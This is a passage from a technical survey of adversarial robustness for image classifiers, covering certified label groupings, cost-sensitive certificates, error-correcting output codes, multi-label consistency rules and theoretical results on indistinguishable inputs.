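$$1 - \frac{\log G}{\log m},$$

while an error or abstention scores zero. With the 19 labels of Cityscapes, "rider" scores 1 and "human", which covers two labels, scores 0.76. A label covering everything would score zero. The table gives the average over all pixels, for 100 copies and a radius of 0.17.

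| Images | Fine labels | Abstentions, SegCertify | Abstentions, adaptive | Score, SegCertify | Score, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19 | 7% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ACDC | 19 | 21% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| PASCAL-Context | 59 | 20% | 16% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 171 | 20% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.60 |

ACDC has street scenes in snow, rain, fog and darkness, and the network tested on them was trained only on Cityscapes. The other two collections show more varied scenes. Pixels at the edges of objects are the least certain, and merging reduced abstentions there from 19% to 14% on Cityscapes. Merging also helped more at higher noise. At a radius of 0.34 on COCO-Stuff-10K, abstentions fell from 45% to 32% and the score rose from 0.31 to 0.35.

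The improvements in score are small and may be slightly overstated, because the experimenters tuned the gap thresholds on 100 of the 200 test images. The drop in abstentions is more reliable, because a group always gets at least as many votes as any label in it.

The score depends on the size of a group, however, not on whether its members are safe to confuse. The network's output often fluctuated between related labels, such as dirt, gravel and sand, but "building" and "person" were also a common combination on Cityscapes. The narrowest group in the tree that contains both is "obstacle". That label may be enough for a car to stop, but not to predict whether the obstacle will move.

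### Sets of labels that may blur together

Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, certify sets of labels without random noise by bounding how fast the gaps between scores can change. In the running example, a perturbation of size 1 can change any gap by at most 2. Cat leads dog by only 1, so the classifier can't certify "cat" alone. But cat and dog both lead truck and ship by at least 3, so they stay the top two labels under any such perturbation. The classifier returns "cat or dog" if a designer has listed the two together in an "affinity set", and otherwise rejects the image.

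This condition is stricter than excluding the vehicles. The set "cat or dog" is certified up to a distance of 1.5, because dog must stay ahead of truck. Keeping cat ahead of every vehicle is enough to stop the classifier from returning one, and cat stays ahead up to a distance of 2.

Affinity sets can overlap, unlike the groups in a tree. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, Leino and Fredrikson let any label share a set with "highway" and "river", since one image may show a road crossing a field. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.141, this raised the share of images with a correct certified answer from 74.9% to 79.8%, and to 81.9% when two crop labels could also share a set. On CIFAR-100, sets based on the dataset's 20 label groups raised the share from 28.1% to 32.3%, but the classifier still rejected 60% of images. Some of each increase comes from the more lenient definition of a correct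 answer.

Leino and Fredrikson also tested their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that chooses among five turning advisories. Gopinath and colleagues had examined 40 regions of its inputs with an exact solver. In nine of these, they proved that some wrong advisories were impossible, but the solver reached its 12-hour limit on others. Leino and Fredrikson's method can certify this kind of property in a single pass through a network, if the network was trained for it.

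### Confusions that carry a cost

When labels are grouped, mistaking one class for another counts the same in both directions, but one mistake is often more harmful. For example, classifying a malicious program as harmless is worse than the reverse. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, represent this difference with a cost matrix. The entry $C_{yj}$ is the harm done when an attacker changes an image of class $y$ so that the classifier labels it $j$, and an entry of zero means that the misclassification is harmless.

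A proof can then ignore the harmless targets. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) splits verification into a separate problem for each target, and a chosen pair requires solving only one of them. Zhang and Evans need a bound that is quick enough to compute during training, so they relax the problem by replacing each unit's bent response curve with a triangle that contains it. The relaxed network can produce every set of scores that the real one can, and some others. If the source label outscores the target in all of them, the target is unreachable.

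Writing $J_{yj}$ for a lower bound on the source's lead over the target, they add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j:\,C_{yj}>0} C_{yj}\,e^{-J_{yj}}\Big).$$

The penalty is large when an expensive target might overtake the source, and confusions with zero cost don't affect it.

The table gives the percentage of source images for which the method could not rule out every costly target. The $L_\infty$ budget was 0.2 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

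| Confusion | Trained against all errors | Trained with the cost matrix |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST, 8 to any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST, any other digit to 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10, frog to bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, cat to plane | 9.30% | 2.60% |
| CIFAR-10, any animal to any vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |
| CIFAR-10, any vehicle to any animal | 12.07% | 8.00% |

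The animal results show that a flat network can be proven to keep adversarial errors within a group of labels. For about 93% of animal images, the proof rules out all four vehicle labels, though only for a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. This figure can exceed the network's accuracy because an animal that the network already mistakes for another animal can count as protected. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose from 68.2% to 73.4%, probably because training no longer had to protect every pair of labels. The networks had at most six layers because the computation required by the original relaxation can grow with the square of the network's size.

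In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the idea work on larger networks. Their pairwise radius is the smoothing radius computed with the chosen target's share instead of the runner-up's. Their groupwise radius uses the largest share among all the costly targets.

The program has to estimate these shares, so it computes two radii and returns the larger. One uses only a lower bound on the top label's share, as in the one-half rule. The other also uses upper bounds on the costly targets' shares, but it divides the permitted error rate $\alpha$ among more estimates, which loosens each bound. The published proof shows that each radius has a failure rate of at most $\alpha$, but choosing between them after seeing the votes can raise the rate to as much as $1.5\alpha$, which matters little when $\alpha$ is 0.1%.

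The Margin-CS training method enlarges the certified radii for label pairs whose confusion is more harmful. On CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, it certified 92.4% of images from one class against one chosen target. The best ordinary smoothing method certified 58.0%, and the best version that only gave sensitive images more weight certified 80.4%. Against all nine wrong labels, Margin-CS certified only 54.8%. In a direct comparison on cat images at a budget of 0.25, the method of Zhang and Evans certified 92.4% against one target and Margin-CS certified 93.5%, but Margin-CS had an overall accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 61.2% for the other method.

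A method may certify more images than the alternatives and still leave most without a guarantee. Xin and colleagues used HAM10k, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, and weighted calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse error. Margin-CS certified 34.4% of the sensitive images, apparently the malignant ones, compared with 21.7% for the best alternative. Even without an attack, it recognised only 41.3% of malignant lesions. Its overall accuracy of 83.2% mostly reflects the large number of benign lesions.

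Average certified accuracy can hide the same asymmetry. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) examines a classifier that decides whether a face is smiling. With ordinary smoothing and strong noise, about 45% of images had correct certified labels, but nearly all of these were faces without a smile. The certificates therefore proved that an attacker could not get many unsmiling faces labeled as smiling, but they gave almost no guarantee against the reverse.

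### What the proofs assume

All of these image certificates cover only perturbations of limited size, and a sticker or a change in lighting can easily exceed an $L_2$ radius of 0.17. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) gives a narrower guarantee, which excludes a chosen target only when the changes are confined to a selected set of pixels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also uses bounds for pairs of classes, but against a separate threat, the flipping of labels in the training data.

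The proofs also take the tree, affinity sets or cost matrix as given. If a designer groups two labels that are dangerous to confuse, or gives their confusion a cost of zero, the proof doesn't cover that confusion. With a cost matrix, the row to use also depends on the correct label, which the system doesn't know in use. If it already mistakes a malignant lesion for a benign one, it will use the wrong row. Leino and Fredrikson make a similar objection to an earlier certificate that depends on the correct label, and their own affinity sets avoid the problem.

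Smoothing also requires many noisy copies of each image. With too few, it usually abstains rather than issuing a false certificate, so images close to the threshold are the ones left unprotected. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 copies of each ImageNet image, which amounts to more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid sampling by building a network whose outputs change no faster than a known rate as the input changes. At a budget of 0.1 on Cityscapes, they certified 81.8% of pixels as correct in about 0.1 seconds per image, while SegCertify took about a minute to certify 83.1%. The gap in coverage was larger at a budget of 0.17, where their network certified 77.3% and SegCertify certified 84.8%.

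They also certified errors in one direction, the failure to mark a polyp in an endoscopy image. Each correctly marked pixel has its own radius. An attacker who wants to change several pixels must divide one perturbation's effect among them, so the squares of their radii can add up to no more than the square of the budget. Adding the smallest squares first gives the largest number of polyp pixels that an attack could hide. This guaranteed that the network would miss at most 61% of polyp pixels at a budget of 0.1 and at most 87% at 0.3.

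## Output codes and label rules that reject invalid predictions

A classifier can output several yes-or-no answers about an image instead of a score for each label. Most combinations of these answers match no label, so changing one answer usually produces a combination that the classifier can correct or reject.

An error-correcting output code gives each label a codeword, which is a string of bits. The classifier predicts a string for each input and returns the label with the nearest codeword. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, trace the method to work by Dietterich and Bakiri in the 1990s, long before its use against adversarial attacks.

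### How many bits an attacker has to change

There are seven ways to split cat, dog, truck and ship into two sets, and a seven-bit code can use all of them. Each column in the table is one bit, and a 1 means the label belongs to the set named at the top.

| Label | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship | Cat or dog | Cat or truck | Cat or ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
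| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of bits in which they differ, which is four for every pair here. Suppose the classifier's bits match the codeword for cat. If an attacker changes one of the four bits that separate cat from truck, the result is one bit away from cat and three away from truck. Two changes give a tie, and three make truck the nearest label. Changing a bit on which cat and truck agree moves the result away from both equally, so it doesn't help. In general, an attacker must change at least $d/2$ bits to reach a label at Hamming distance $d$.

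The "cat or dog" bit separates animals from vehicles, as a root classifier would, but it is only one of the four bits used to choose the label. An attacker can make the classifier output "truck" by changing the other three bits, so proving that this bit never changes does not rule out that error.

If each bit has its own certified radius, truck is unreachable from cat within the second-smallest radius of the four bits that separate them, because at most one of those bits can change within that distance. This guarantee holds however the bits are related, but the second-smallest radius may be hardly larger than the smallest. To get more protection from a code, a designer has to assume that an attacker must change the bits one by one and that each additional bit requires a larger perturbation.

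Most of the neural networks in these tests compute a number between −1 and 1 for each bit and choose the codeword that correlates best with those numbers, rather than counting matching bits. Reversing one bit can then be enough to change the prediction. Suppose the four bits that separate cat from truck favour cat with strengths of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Reversing the first changes the total from 1.5 to −0.3, so truck outscores cat even though three of the four bits still favour cat.

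### What shared features do to the cost

Suppose an attacker has to change $n$ bits, and changing any one of them alone takes an $L_2$ perturbation of size $m$. Changing them all takes a perturbation of size $m\sqrt{n}$ if the bits respond to perpendicular directions in the image, but only $m$ if they all respond to the same direction. The argument about a root and a leaf is the case $n = 2$.

Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, give a general formula. Let $J$ be a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs, and let $v$ list the required changes in those outputs. If the network is roughly linear near the image, the smallest perturbation that produces these changes has size

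$$\sqrt{v^{\top}(JJ^{\top})^{-1}v}.$$

The matrix $JJ^{\top}$ contains the overlaps between the gradients. If the directions of the required changes all have the same cosine $c$ with one another, where $c$ is at least zero and less than 1, the formula becomes

$$m\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}}.$$

| Cosine between directions | 4 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits | Limit for very long codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
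| 0 | 2.00$m$ | 2.83$m$ | 4.00$m$ | none |
| 0.2 | 1.58$m$ | 1.83$m$ | 2.00$m$ | 2.24$m$ |
| 0.5 | 1.26$m$ | 1.33$m$ | 1.37$m$ | 1.41$m$ |
| 1 | $m$ | $m$ | $m$ | $m$ |

Even a modest overlap therefore limits how much a longer code helps. With a cosine of 0.2, the required perturbation never exceeds 2.24$m$, however many bits the code has. Under $L_\infty$, bits that depend on separate pixels don't increase the required perturbation at all, as with a root and a leaf. In both cases, if $m$ is tiny, the required perturbation is tiny too.

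A code can also use only a limited number of different splits of the labels. With four labels there are seven, so an eighth bit has to repeat one. A designer could add copies of the "cat or dog" bit to increase the Hamming distance between animals and vehicles, but a perturbation that fools one copy may well fool the others.

Redundant bits in an output code can be hard to spot, because two columns that differ in every entry can still split the labels the same way. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (Song, Kang and Tay, 2021) gives an example with three labels, in which one bit has the values 1, 0, 0 and another has 0, 1, 1. Both bits separate the first label from the other two.

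### Attacks on the first defence

Verma and Swami proposed output codes as a defence against adversarial attacks in 2019. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) identify three ideas behind the defence: a decoder that leaves more room for uncertain answers, codewords that are far apart, and several separately trained networks whose errors are less correlated. The best version used a 16-bit Hadamard code, with four networks computing four bits each. Any two codewords in this code differ in eight bits, so the code itself protects no better against a cat being classified as a truck than as a dog.

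In the first tests, an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images against an ordinary classifier, but on only 29% against the coded one. The coded classifier's reported accuracy was 57.4% under strong attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to less than 5% at the same budget. Philippon and Gagné explain that the defence's final steps were numerically unstable and hid the gradients from standard attacks. Tramèr and colleagues avoided those steps by computing perturbations directly from the output bits.

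Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, tested targeted attacks instead. Their network had a separate branch for each bit, with the first six layers shared by all branches. They attacked 300 images from each of three collections, including one of German road signs, and chose each target label at random. The table shows the share of attacks that reached the target.

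| Images | Bits | Carlini–Wagner attack, adapted to codes | New attack on the bits | Carlini–Wagner attack on an ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, 32 labels | 32 | 42.3% | 93.3% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 92.6% | 98.6% | 100% |
| MNIST | 16 | 57.6% | 72.3% | 78.0% |

Zhang and colleagues found that they could change one bit while leaving the others almost unchanged, so the branches were at least partly independent. But successful perturbations against the coded classifiers were typically only about 1.2 times as large as those against ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10, and 1.5 times as large on road signs. The road-sign code has a distance of 16, so a targeted attack must change at least eight bits. If the bits responded to perpendicular directions, and each was as hard to change as an ordinary label, the perturbations would be about 2.8 times as large. The measured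 ratio was lower, so either the bits overlapped or each was easier to change than an ordinary label, and the published results don't show which.

The coded classifier usually gave its predictions on adversarial images a low probability, so a defender could try rejecting uncertain predictions. Zhang and colleagues overcame this defense on CIFAR-10 by continuing each attack until the classifier was more confident. The target label's average probability rose from 0.55 to 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the correct label on unaltered images. The success rate fell only from 88.0% to 82.7%, and the perturbations became about 1.4 times as large.

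The attack in *JMA* works with any output encoding. It calculates which output changes reach the target with the smallest perturbation of the image, even if another set would change fewer bits. If the network isn't linear enough for this calculation, the attack takes a small step and recalculates. Against coded classifiers, it reached a random target for 98% of road signs and 100% of CIFAR-10 and MNIST images. The typical change per pixel value was about 3 of the 255 brightness steps for road signs and CIFAR-10. A road sign took about 9 seconds, compared with 39 minutes for the best run of the 2020 attack in the same test. Output codes with partly shared networks therefore don't stop targeted attacks, and they no longer make them slow.

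### Giving each bit its own features

Later designs tried to make the bits rely on different features. Song and colleagues chose codes in which both the codewords and the questions the bits answer differ as much as possible. They also added a training term meant to stop the features for one bit from being useful for another. In a ten-bit CIFAR-10 classifier, this term raised accuracy under PGD attack from 17.0% to 41.2%.

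These figures are probably too high. At a budget of 0.04, the same study reports 71.6% accuracy for its 30-bit classifier and 63.1% for the defence of Verma and Swami. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced that defence's accuracy to under 5% at a smaller budget, so the study's attacks must have missed many errors. This also casts doubt on one of the study's more surprising results. The 30-bit classifier shared most of its layers between bits, and when Song and colleagues gave every bit a completely separate network, accuracy under attack fell to 51.1%. They blame overfitting, since the separate networks had about 17 times as many weights in total.

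Philippon and Gagné found the opposite using stronger attacks, some of which bypassed steps that can hide gradients. They compared classifiers in which each feature extractor, the part of a network that computes features, was used by four bits, two bits or only one. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under the most successful attack of each kind, with perturbations of up to 0.031 in $L_\infty$ and 1.0 in $L_2$.

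| Bits per feature extractor | 16-bit code, $L_\infty$ | 16-bit code, $L_2$ | 32-bit code, $L_\infty$ | 32-bit code, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 12.2% | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 26.4% | 27.0% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The most direct evidence that sharing features undermines a code comes from comparing three designs for 16-bit codes. The codewords were equally far apart in all three, but accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack was about 19 times higher with separate networks than when four bits shared each feature extractor. Using more networks doesn't explain the difference by itself. In the same study, attacks fooled a group of 16 separate networks on nearly every image when each network chose among all ten labels, so the networks also need to have different classification tasks.

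Doubling the code length did not help once the networks were separate. That fits the cost formula, whose value levels off as the code gets longer if the networks still overlap. The 32-bit code also allowed more similar questions. In the 16-bit code, any two questions had to differ on at least three of the ten labels, even after swapping yes and no in one of them. In the 32-bit code, they had to differ on at least one label after such a swap.

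An accuracy of 26% is still well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017 with a single adversarially trained network at almost the same budget. Separating the features forces an attack to change more of them, and adversarial training makes each one harder to change, so a designer can try to do both. Philippon and Gagné argue that training should attack each bit's network separately, and report that this makes the classifier more robust. An attack on the whole classifier only has to fool the networks for about half of the bits that differ between two labels, so the other networks learn little from it.

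In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen (2025) developed three ways to learn the codewords from the data instead of designing them by hand or choosing them at random. They report greater robustness than two baselines on four datasets.

### Rules about which labels can occur together

A multi-label classifier decides separately whether each label applies, so one photograph can receive "cat", "animal" and "truck". A consistency check rejects any prediction that breaks a rule such as "a cat is an animal". This check would reject the predictions for pictures that the hyperbolic vision-language model labelled correctly but assigned to the wrong group.

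A classifier with the labels cat, dog, animal, truck, ship and vehicle can output 64 combinations of labels. Only 25 are valid if cats and dogs must be animals, and trucks and ships must be vehicles. The table shows how many labels an attacker has to change when the original prediction is "cat, animal".

| Attacker's goal | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Add "dog" | 1 | 1 |
| Add "truck" | 1 | 2 |
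| Remove "cat" | 1 | 1 |
| Remove "animal" | 1 | 2 |
| Replace "cat" with "dog" | 2 | 2 |
| Replace "cat" with "truck" | 2 | 3 |

The check makes it harder to add a label from another group but does not prevent confusion between labels in the same group. It also accepts any wrong prediction that obeys the rules. An attacker can still change "cat, animal" to "truck, vehicle", because the check compares the labels only with one another and not with the image.

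Tondi and colleagues note that a set of allowed label combinations works somewhat like a code. It is a weak code because valid combinations can differ in a single label. The invalid prediction "cat" without "animal" is one change away from both "cat, animal" and no labels. The rules don't determine which of the two is correct, so the classifier can only reject the prediction. This makes an attack easier when the attacker only wants to stop the classifier from giving an answer.

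The attacker may also need very little extra perturbation to change the additional labels. Adding features of a truck, for example, will probably raise the score for "vehicle" as well. Yang, Han and Zhang (2020) note in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* that a successful attack on one label tends to shift the predictions for closely correlated labels.

### How many labels one perturbation can change

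Yang and colleagues define the attackability of a classifier at an image $x$ as the largest number of labels that a perturbation within the budget can make wrong:

$$C_\varepsilon(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \#\{\, j : h_j(x+\delta) \ne y_j \,\}.$$

Here $h_j$ is the classifier's yes-or-no answer for label $j$, and $y_j$ is the correct answer. This number doesn't reflect the label rules, so it can include combinations that a consistency check would reject.

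Calculating the largest number of labels an attack can change is NP-hard, because the number of possible label sets grows exponentially. Yang and colleagues estimate it by adding one label at a time. At each step, they pick a label whose score is close to zero relative to how fast it changes with the image. Finding ten changeable labels out of 20 takes nine attacks this way, compared with 164 when trying an attack for every candidate label.

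Their motivating example shows why an attacker might prefer a believable combination of labels. The maker of a stalking app may alter it to hide the labels for secretly recording calls or reading private files, but keep the label for location tracking so that it looks like a parental-control app. No general rule about labels would make that combination invalid.

They also proved an upper bound on the expected loss under attack, and this bound falls as the rank of the classifier's weight matrices falls. (A low-rank matrix computes all its outputs from a few underlying directions.) In tests on four datasets, a penalty that favours low rank reduced the number of labels an attacker could change more than adversarial training did, and combining the two worked best. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered data. The benefit may not come from low rank itself, because the penalty also shrinks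 the weights, which makes scores change more slowly. This could explain why the result seems to conflict with the finding that shared directions help attackers.

Attackability concerns the labels that are easiest to change, whereas a targeted attack must produce one exact combination of labels. Tondi and colleagues tested targeted attacks on VOC2012, a photo dataset with 20 object labels and therefore about a million possible combinations. They counted an attack as successful only if all 20 predictions matched the target.

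| Labels to change | Target combination | Success against Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 | Taken from the training data | 100% |
| 5 | Random | 95% |
| 10 | Random | 88% |
| 20 | Every answer reversed | 26% |

Attempts to change ten random labels succeeded every time against three other networks, including a vision transformer and one built on CLIP. How many labels an attacker can change therefore depends a good deal on the network.

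The size of the change also depends on which labels are combined. At the same step size, the typical change per pixel value was 2.6 times as large for five random labels as for about two labels with a target from the training data. If the directions for the individual labels had been perpendicular, it would have been only 1.5 times as large. One likely reason for the difference is that random targets often require the network to separate labels that usually occur together, which pushes the image in conflicting directions.

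NUS-WIDE, a photograph collection with 81 labels, is a better test of label rules because it has both general labels such as "vehicle" and specific ones such as "car". Tondi and colleagues changed ten randomly chosen labels in a network's predictions for up to 100% of the images, depending on the settings. Random changes can produce "car" without "vehicle", so the network does not appear to prevent such invalid combinations, and a separate check could reject some of them.

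But an attacker can choose a valid target. In 2024, Mahmood and Elhamifar published an attack that searches a graph of label relationships and keeps all the predicted labels consistent. Tondi and colleagues compared this attack with their own on NUS-WIDE, using targets that obey the rules.

| Target | Average labels to change | Mahmood and Elhamifar | *JMA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A combination found in the data | 4.4 | 20% | 100% |
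| No labels at all | 2.9 | 48% | 100% |

The successful *JMA* perturbations typically changed pixel values by less than a third of one brightness level, so rounding might undo some of them. At the same step size, changing ten random labels took a perturbation about twice as large as reaching a label combination found in the data. The difference in the number of changed labels would explain only a factor of 1.5. A consistency check may therefore mostly exclude targets that were already harder to reach and leave valid combinations that are easy to reach.

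Research on defending multi-label classifiers is scarcer. *LESSON* (2024), a study of attacks that inject false data, mentions one defence based on domain knowledge and another based on randomized smoothing. The two could complement each other. If every truck and ship must also be labelled "vehicle", a certificate that "vehicle" stays absent would also rule out every valid prediction containing "truck" or "ship".

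## Labels described by overlapping sets of features

Some classifiers describe each label by a set of features that people can name, and return the label whose description best fits the image. The designer of an output code can choose codewords that are far apart, but the overlap between these descriptions depends on which features the labeled things actually share, as a cat and a tiger do.

### Counting the attributes that differ

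The table describes four animals by six attributes.

| Animal | Fur | Four legs | Tail | Stripes | Hooves | Claws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tiger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Horse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cat and tiger differ in one attribute, as do horse and zebra. Cat and horse differ in two, as do tiger and zebra. Cat and zebra differ in three, as do tiger and horse. No pair can differ in more than three, because all four animals have fur, four legs and a tail. If all labels share $s$ of their $n$ attributes, two labels can differ in at most $n - s$. Adding another common attribute, such as a backbone, lengthens the descriptions but doesn't add any differences between labels.

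The number of differing attributes predicts the required perturbation size only if all attributes are equally hard to change. Suppose the classifier predicts a strength for each attribute and returns the animal whose row is nearest in straight-line distance. Suppose each attribute also responds to its own perpendicular direction in the image, and changing any attribute from 0 to 1 takes an $L_2$ perturbation of size 1. The attacker has to move the prediction halfway to the target's row, so a target that differs in $d$ attributes requires a perturbation of size $\sqrt{d}/2$. If hooves and claws each take only 0.2 to change, ranking the targets by required perturbation size gives a different order.

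| Target, starting from cat | Differing attributes | Cost if all are equally hard | Cost if hooves and claws are easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Horse | 2 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Zebra | 3 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

Horse is now by far the easiest target, even though tiger shares more features with cat. If the hoof and claw features responded to the same direction in the image, one change could alter both, as with the bits of an output code.

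### One unnecessary feature

A person would use all the attributes above, but a trained classifier may also rely on features that people ignore. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, compare a classifier with a human judge. Each computes features from an input and applies a simple rule to them. Each also has its own measure of the distance between two inputs' features, $D_{\text{classifier}}$ and $D_{\text{judge}}$. The classifier is "strong-robust" if it almost always (with probability above $1-\eta$) gives the same label to two inputs that the judge labels alike and that are less than $\delta_2$ apart under $D_{\text{judge}}$.

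Their main theorem assumes that the classifier is continuous almost everywhere, which means that the label stays constant within some distance of almost every input, measured in the classifier's own features. Under that assumption, the theorem says that the classifier is strong-robust if and only if every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$ satisfies

$$D_{\text{judge}}(u,v)<\delta_2 \;\Rightarrow\; D_{\text{classifier}}(u,v)<\delta_1.$$

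In words, whatever looks close to the judge must also be close for the classifier. (The paper calls this a "finer" topology for the classifier, but the usual term for it is coarser.)

In the "if" half of the proof, two inputs that look alike to the judge are close in the classifier's features, and by continuity they get the same label. This step uses one distance $\delta_1$ for all inputs, so it also requires that almost no inputs lie within $\delta_1$ of a decision boundary.

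If the condition in the "only if" half fails, some pair of inputs looks alike to the judge but is far apart in the classifier's features. The proof's conclusion that the classifier gives the two inputs different labels doesn't follow from continuity. A classifier that labels everything "cat" is strong-robust whatever features it computes, so this half also requires the assumption that inputs far apart in feature space get different labels.

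Suppose the classifier's feature space is $\mathbb{R}^{n_1}$ and the judge's is $\mathbb{R}^{n_2}$, with distances given by norms. The best-known consequence is that the classifier is not strong-robust if it uses all of the judge's features and at least one unnecessary feature, so that $n_1 > n_2$.

A person tells a zebra from a horse by its stripes, but a classifier might also count background grass as evidence for "zebra". Changing the grass doesn't move the image in the person's feature space, so an attacker can change it without limit. If the classifier gives grass any weight, a large enough change will outweigh the missing stripes.

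The result is so strong because it assumes the attacker can add features without limit. Suppose horse leads zebra by 1 and each unit of grass closes the gap by 0.01, so the attacker needs 100 units to close it. If a perturbation budget on the pixels allows only five, the gap shrinks to 0.95 and the attack fails. The result therefore doesn't show that one unnecessary feature makes an attack possible within a given budget.

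Features shared between labels also matter for untargeted attacks. Grass that counts equally toward "horse" and "zebra" cannot make the classifier mistake one for the other, just as fur cannot for cat and dog, but grass might make it mistake a cat for a horse or a zebra.

Wang and colleagues distinguish four cases. The conclusions about robustness carry the assumptions above.

| Classifier uses unnecessary features | Classifier uses all necessary features | Strong-robust | Can be accurate |
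|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

The third row holds even if the classifier and the judge measure distance with different norms, because the same sequences of points converge under every norm on $\mathbb{R}^n$. But convergence concerns arbitrarily small distances, and the choice of norm still matters a great deal at any fixed budget. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, a change of size 1 in $L_\infty$ can have size 55 in $L_2$.

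The theory fits some security software better than photographs, because attackers can often freely change the irrelevant features that such software uses. Wang and colleagues cite an attack that evaded two classifiers of malicious PDF files every time. Both classifiers used features that had nothing to do with whether a file was harmful, such as whether it had a long comment section.

### Images that people cannot tell apart

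Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, replaces the judge's distance with the yes-or-no question of whether an observer can tell two inputs apart. He calls two different inputs Doppelgängers if the observer cannot tell them apart. In one example, the image network MobileNetV2 labels one cat photograph "tabby" and another "Persian", although most people cannot tell the two photographs apart.

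This relation is not transitive. Suppose a person cannot tell two lights apart if their intensities differ by less than 10%. Among lights of intensity 100, 108, 116 and 125, each looks the same as its neighbours, but the person can distinguish 100 from 116 and 108 from 125.

Kamberov represents the relation by giving every input $x$ a set of features $\Phi_x$, chosen so that two inputs share a feature exactly when they are indistinguishable:

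$$\Phi_x \cap \Phi_y \neq \varnothing \;\Longleftrightarrow\; x \approx y.$$

Three features are enough for the four lights. The lights of 100 and 108 share feature $a$, 108 and 116 share $b$, and 116 and 125 share $c$. These features are much more specific than fur or stripes, since a cat and a tiger both have fur but people don't confuse them.

The supplement to *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that inputs can always be given features so that two inputs are indistinguishable exactly when they share a feature, provided that every input is indistinguishable from itself and that indistinguishability works in both directions. The proof treats every group of mutually indistinguishable inputs as a feature, and gives each input the groups that contain it. Two indistinguishable inputs form such a group by themselves, so they share a feature. Conversely, two inputs in the same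 group are indistinguishable by definition. This can take an enormous number of features, and Kamberov regards it as an open question whether brains use anything similar.

Call a classifier safe if it never gives different labels to two indistinguishable inputs. To find out when one exists, link every input to its Doppelgängers, then to their Doppelgängers, and so on. This divides the inputs into $p$ separate linked groups. Kamberov proves the following for classifiers that use each of their $m$ labels at least once:

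- If $p \ge 2$, a safe classifier exists for every $m$ from 2 to $p$.
- If $m > p$, every classifier gives different labels to some indistinguishable pair.

The proof uses a chain of Doppelgängers. If the two ends have different labels, then some two neighbours in the chain also have different labels, even though they are indistinguishable. A safe classifier must therefore give each linked group a single label, so $p$ groups can have at most $p$ different labels. If $m$ is at most $p$, the designer can divide the groups among the labels.

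The four lights form one linked group, so no classifier can safely label some of them "dim" and others "bright". If the two middle lights never occurred, there would be two groups and the task would be easy.

A classifier is also unsafe if it uses more labels than there are features, provided that the set of features is finite and satisfies the condition above, and that every feature belongs to at least one input. Each label needs at least one feature among its inputs, so if there are more labels than features, two labels must share a feature. Some input with one label is then indistinguishable from some input with the other. This is only a partial test. For the four lights, which have three features, it rules out four labels, but the chain argument already rules out two.

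If nobody can see one pixel change by one brightness step, a chain of invisible steps connects every possible image to every other. All images then form one linked group, so no classifier that uses two or more labels to classify every possible image is safe. A safe classifier can exist only for a limited collection of images with gaps in it, which resembles the separation condition of Pal and colleagues. The theorem doesn't establish how many images are vulnerable, and the unavoidable pairs may be strange blends that no camera would produce.

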